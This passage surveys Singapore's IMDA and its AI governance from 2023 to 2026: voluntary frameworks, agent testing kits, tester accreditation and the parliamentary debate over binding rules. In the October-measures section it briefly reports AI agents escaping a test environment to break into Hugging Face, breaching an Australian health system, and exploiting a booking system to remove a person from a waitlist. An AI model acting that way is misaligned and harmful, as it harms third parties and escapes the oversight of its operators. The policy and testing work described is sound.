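In 2023 IMDA released the software's code for anyone to use and set up the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. The Foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, according to *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), an article on the website of the Economic Development Board, which promotes investment in Singapore. Google and Microsoft, which had advised IMDA on its guidance as members of the Advisory Council, were among the Foundation's founding members.

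In May 2024, IMDA and the Foundation published a Model Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Like the earlier editions, it was voluntary. Those editions were mainly for companies that used AI to make decisions. The new one also covered the developers of the underlying models, with advice on reporting incidents, tracing where content came from and having outsiders test a model.

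That year the government designated the Digital Trust Centre, which IMDA had helped fund at Nanyang Technological University, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The institute tests and evaluates AI models for safety risks, so IMDA could draw on a specialist laboratory instead of building its own.

IMDA then turned to applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2025 it held a four-week public consultation on a guide to testing them, which closed on 25 June according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. Software was to follow through the Foundation's Project Moonshot, a toolkit for app developers. IMDA published the finished guide, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, in January 2026. It describes how to test for five risks before an application goes live and gives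 advice on deciding what score is good enough, which AI Verify had left to companies.

### The ministry's new name

The Ministry of Communications and Information became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) on 8 July 2024. Its statutory boards are the National Library Board and the two agencies that took over the halves of the old IDA, IMDA and GovTech. MDDI also manages the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), which formally belongs to the Prime Minister's Office.

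IMDA's powers come from Acts of Parliament, so they did not change with the ministry's name. The grouping of agencies does affect how they work. Chee (2026) reported in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach* that IMDA, CSA and GovTech are working with Google and other companies to test AI agents in "sandboxes", closed environments where mistakes do no outside harm. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported in June that IMDA also has a partnership with Microsoft on AI safety.

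IMDA handles both AI and data protection in one group, the Data Innovation and Protection Group. Denise Wong, an assistant chief executive, runs the group and oversees policy on data and AI governance. On 1 April 2026 she also became Commissioner of the PDPC, where she had been deputy since July 2023. According to PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026), she is in charge of all the commission's regulatory and enforcement decisions.

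IMDA's chief executive had previously been Commissioner. Giving the post to Wong puts a little distance between enforcement and the head of an agency that promotes industry. But in her other job she still reports to the chief executive, and that job includes promotional work, which the PDPC calls "ecosystem development". The arrangement does make it easier to keep advice on AI consistent with decisions under the PDPA.

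### Guidance for agents and chatbots

IMDA's AI work in 2026 focused mainly on agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser or a payment account to carry out multi-step tasks for a user. When an agent goes wrong, it can delete a file or spend money rather than just give a bad answer, as a chatbot would.

The minister, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's Model Framework for AI agents in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that she chose a global event partly so that foreign providers would know what Singapore expected of them.

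The law firm Rajah & Tann (2026) divides the advice into four areas. Companies should limit the risks in advance, for example by restricting an agent's access to tools and data. They should name the points where a human must approve an action. They should add technical controls, such as baseline tests and a list of services the agent may use. They should also tell users what the agent does and train them to use it responsibly.

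The approval points deal with a problem from the first Model Framework, which had companies choose one level of human involvement for each kind of decision. An agent may take dozens of mostly trivial steps, too many for anyone to usefully approve them all. IMDA therefore advises companies to identify the steps that matter enough to need approval. One of its examples, as The Star reported, is permanently deleting data. Another is a delivery agent picking a route twice as long as the median, which is harmless in itself but may mean something has gone wrong. In May 2026 IMDA added case studies of companies applying the advice, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

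In July IMDA published voluntary transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots, along with an "infocard" standard (Singapore Business Review's *IMDA launches infocard standard for AI chatbot transparency* (2026)). They are aimed at consumers more directly than most of its earlier AI guidance. The guidelines encourage companies to explain what their chatbots can do, where they fall short and what safeguards they have.

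### The October measures

By October 2026 AI agents had caused several well-known incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health system in June. On 14 October IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced three measures, described in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

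He began with a starter kit for testing agents, a guide in four steps:

1. Identify the risks of the particular agent.
2. Design tests for them.
3. Analyse the results, including the logs of what the agent did.
4. Keep monitoring the agent once it is in use, and test it again.

Testers following the guide look at how an agent carried out a task as well as the outcome. They check which tools the agent used, what information it opened, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. In one of Ng's examples, a user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place could have marked that as a success.

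IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, as well as government agencies and the AI Safety Institute, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). The toolkit suits businesses that want to deploy an agent. It would have done little about the Australian breach, which involved a foreign developer's experimental agent.

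Ng also named the first five firms accredited under the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which Teo had announced on 18 May: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation runs the programme for firms that test other companies' generative AI applications. It examines their technical skill, finances, operations and track record, charges no fee, and accredits them for 12 months. An accredited firm gives a company an outside opinion, unlike the self-assessment guide of 2020.

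AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes the limits of outside assessment. Accreditation covers specified kinds of testing and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. An assessment applies to the system as it was on the day, and excludes later updates and any risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. Excluding the connection risks matters for agents, which do much of their work through those systems.

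The programme also has a promotional side. Applicants must commit to doing business in Singapore, and the Foundation offers them introductions to possible customers. IMDA's guidance also creates demand for the testing firms' services. When the framework for agents came out in January, TechNode Global quoted April Chin, co-chief executive of Resaro, praising it.

The third measure was the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, which is to strengthen telecoms and media companies against cyberattacks that use AI. Its more than 20 members come from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI. They will work on responding to attacks faster, fixing weaknesses in critical systems and sharing intelligence about new techniques. They expect to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027. Unlike the other two measures, the taskforce deals with industries that IMDA already licenses.

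### What the law provides

Parliament has amended IMDA's Act since 2016 without giving the agency a function that names AI. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 provides for two additions to the list of functions in section 5(1): setting up and running systems for promoting online safety, and supplying staff and administrative support to a new Commissioner of Online Safety (LawPlayer, *Section 111 — Related amendment to Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*). These functions may require IMDA to deal with harmful images made by AI, but its task there is online safety, whatever tool produced the image.

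On 6 May 2026, Tan Kiat How, IMDA's former chief executive and by then senior minister of state at MDDI, presented an amendment bill on the media market. Under the bill, anyone acquiring 30 per cent or more of a major media company, or taking control of it, would need IMDA's approval. The bill would also let IMDA order a media company to stop treating consumers unfairly, even if the company had broken no existing rule. Tan mentioned AI once, saying that these companies shape what citizens know "in the age of AI and disinformation".

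IMDA's AI work therefore still appears to rest on the general functions it was given in 2016, with the testing tools falling mostly under promoting information technology and the voluntary frameworks under promoting self-regulation. Outside the PDPA and its telecoms and media licences, IMDA has no power to impose duties on a company merely because it sells or uses AI.

The May bill contains a possible model for such a power. One clause would let IMDA approve a standard written by an outside body, such as an industry association, and require media companies to comply with it. Tan called this practical because it avoids writing the same rules twice. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation already have frameworks and testing guides that could serve as standards for AI, but the bill would not let IMDA make them compulsory for AI companies in general.

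### The argument in Parliament over binding rules

Members of parliament from both sides have asked the ministry whether this should change. In October 2025, Andre Low of the opposition Workers' Party asked how the government planned to regulate agents and whether the plan included new legal powers. MDDI (2025) replied that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges" and that existing laws already covered them. It named the PDPA, the Broadcasting Act and the Workplace Fairness Act, and guidelines for healthcare, finance and law.

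This argument has considerable merit. An employer who rejects an applicant unfairly does the same wrong whether a manager or a program made the choice, so a law against unfair hiring does not need to mention AI. The government has also passed laws where it saw gaps, such as one against digitally manipulated content about election candidates. But such laws mostly deal with particular harms. They generally do not require a company to test an agent before releasing it, or to tell people that they are dealing with one.

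The ministry's second argument is that the methods are not ready. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou of the ruling People's Action Party asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. He also asked how the ministry would audit AI models against the Model Framework. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured, but it did not say whether it would audit any models.

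Requiring companies to pass a test is hard when experts disagree about what it should measure. IMDA is trying to settle that disagreement. In April, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency that supports businesses, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, as AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) noted. If such standards are accepted, the disagreement will be a weaker reason to delay mandatory testing.

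It is also a poor argument against duties that need no test, such as disclosure. Sylvia Lim of the Workers' Party pointed out in May that nothing explicitly required companies to disclose their use of agents, and asked what would prompt the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied that the framework already advised companies to tell users when they were dealing with an agent. It did not say what would prompt enforceable standards, only that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would adjust the framework as necessary.

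On 7 July Alex Yeo, also of the ruling party, asked what the government meant when it said it would regulate "where necessary and effective", and he got the fullest answer. According to MDDI (2026), the need for regulation depends on how a company deploys the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The ministry added that guidelines could start out voluntary and give regulators feedback for later policy. Iswaran had said much the same about the first Model Framework in 2019.

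These are sensible factors, but the ministry set no threshold for any of them, so a company cannot tell from the reply whether its own system is close to needing regulation. Yeo had also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as those about jobs. The reply covered employers' duty to hire fairly but not human oversight.

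MDDI reused its July reply to Yeo when similar questions followed. Cai asked in August what standard of care applied to companies deploying agents, and whether rules for high-consequence uses would become mandatory. MDDI (2026) referred him to the July reply on the second question. In September Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosure when AI is used in healthcare, with children or with personal data. MDDI (2026) called IMDA's chatbot guidelines "a voluntary baseline" and again referred to the July reply.

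Outside Parliament, Teo went further. On 17 September she compared AI with civil aviation, where "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" keep passengers safe, and said AI would eventually need "similar set-ups". Most of those aviation rules are mandatory for airlines. Later that month Singapore joined the European Union and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on the most advanced models.

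After the news of the Australian breach, at least three members asked the ministry about agents. In a written reply on 6 October, Teo said that Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026)). She did not promise a law, and safeguards could take other forms. The next day, Tan Kiat How told the House that the government was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to the greater autonomy of agents. His words, as quoted in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026), were almost identical to the ministry's reply to Low a year before.

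Alex Yam asked whether AI developers had to report incidents promptly to the authorities, since OpenAI had found the Australian breach in August and taken weeks to report it. Tan Kiat How said that Singapore welcomed companies taking responsibility, but that organisations had to protect themselves and the country could not "just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us". He did not say whether developers had such a duty, but said the government would keep reviewing its existing incident reporting rules.

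On 4 November Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone could check who an agent belongs to and what it is allowed to do. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, supported the aim but did not commit to building a registry, as AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reported. IMDA is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to find out whether the domain name system, which matches website names to the computers that host them, could also identify agents. The government will wait to see how industry standards develop before deciding whether the country needs its own registry.
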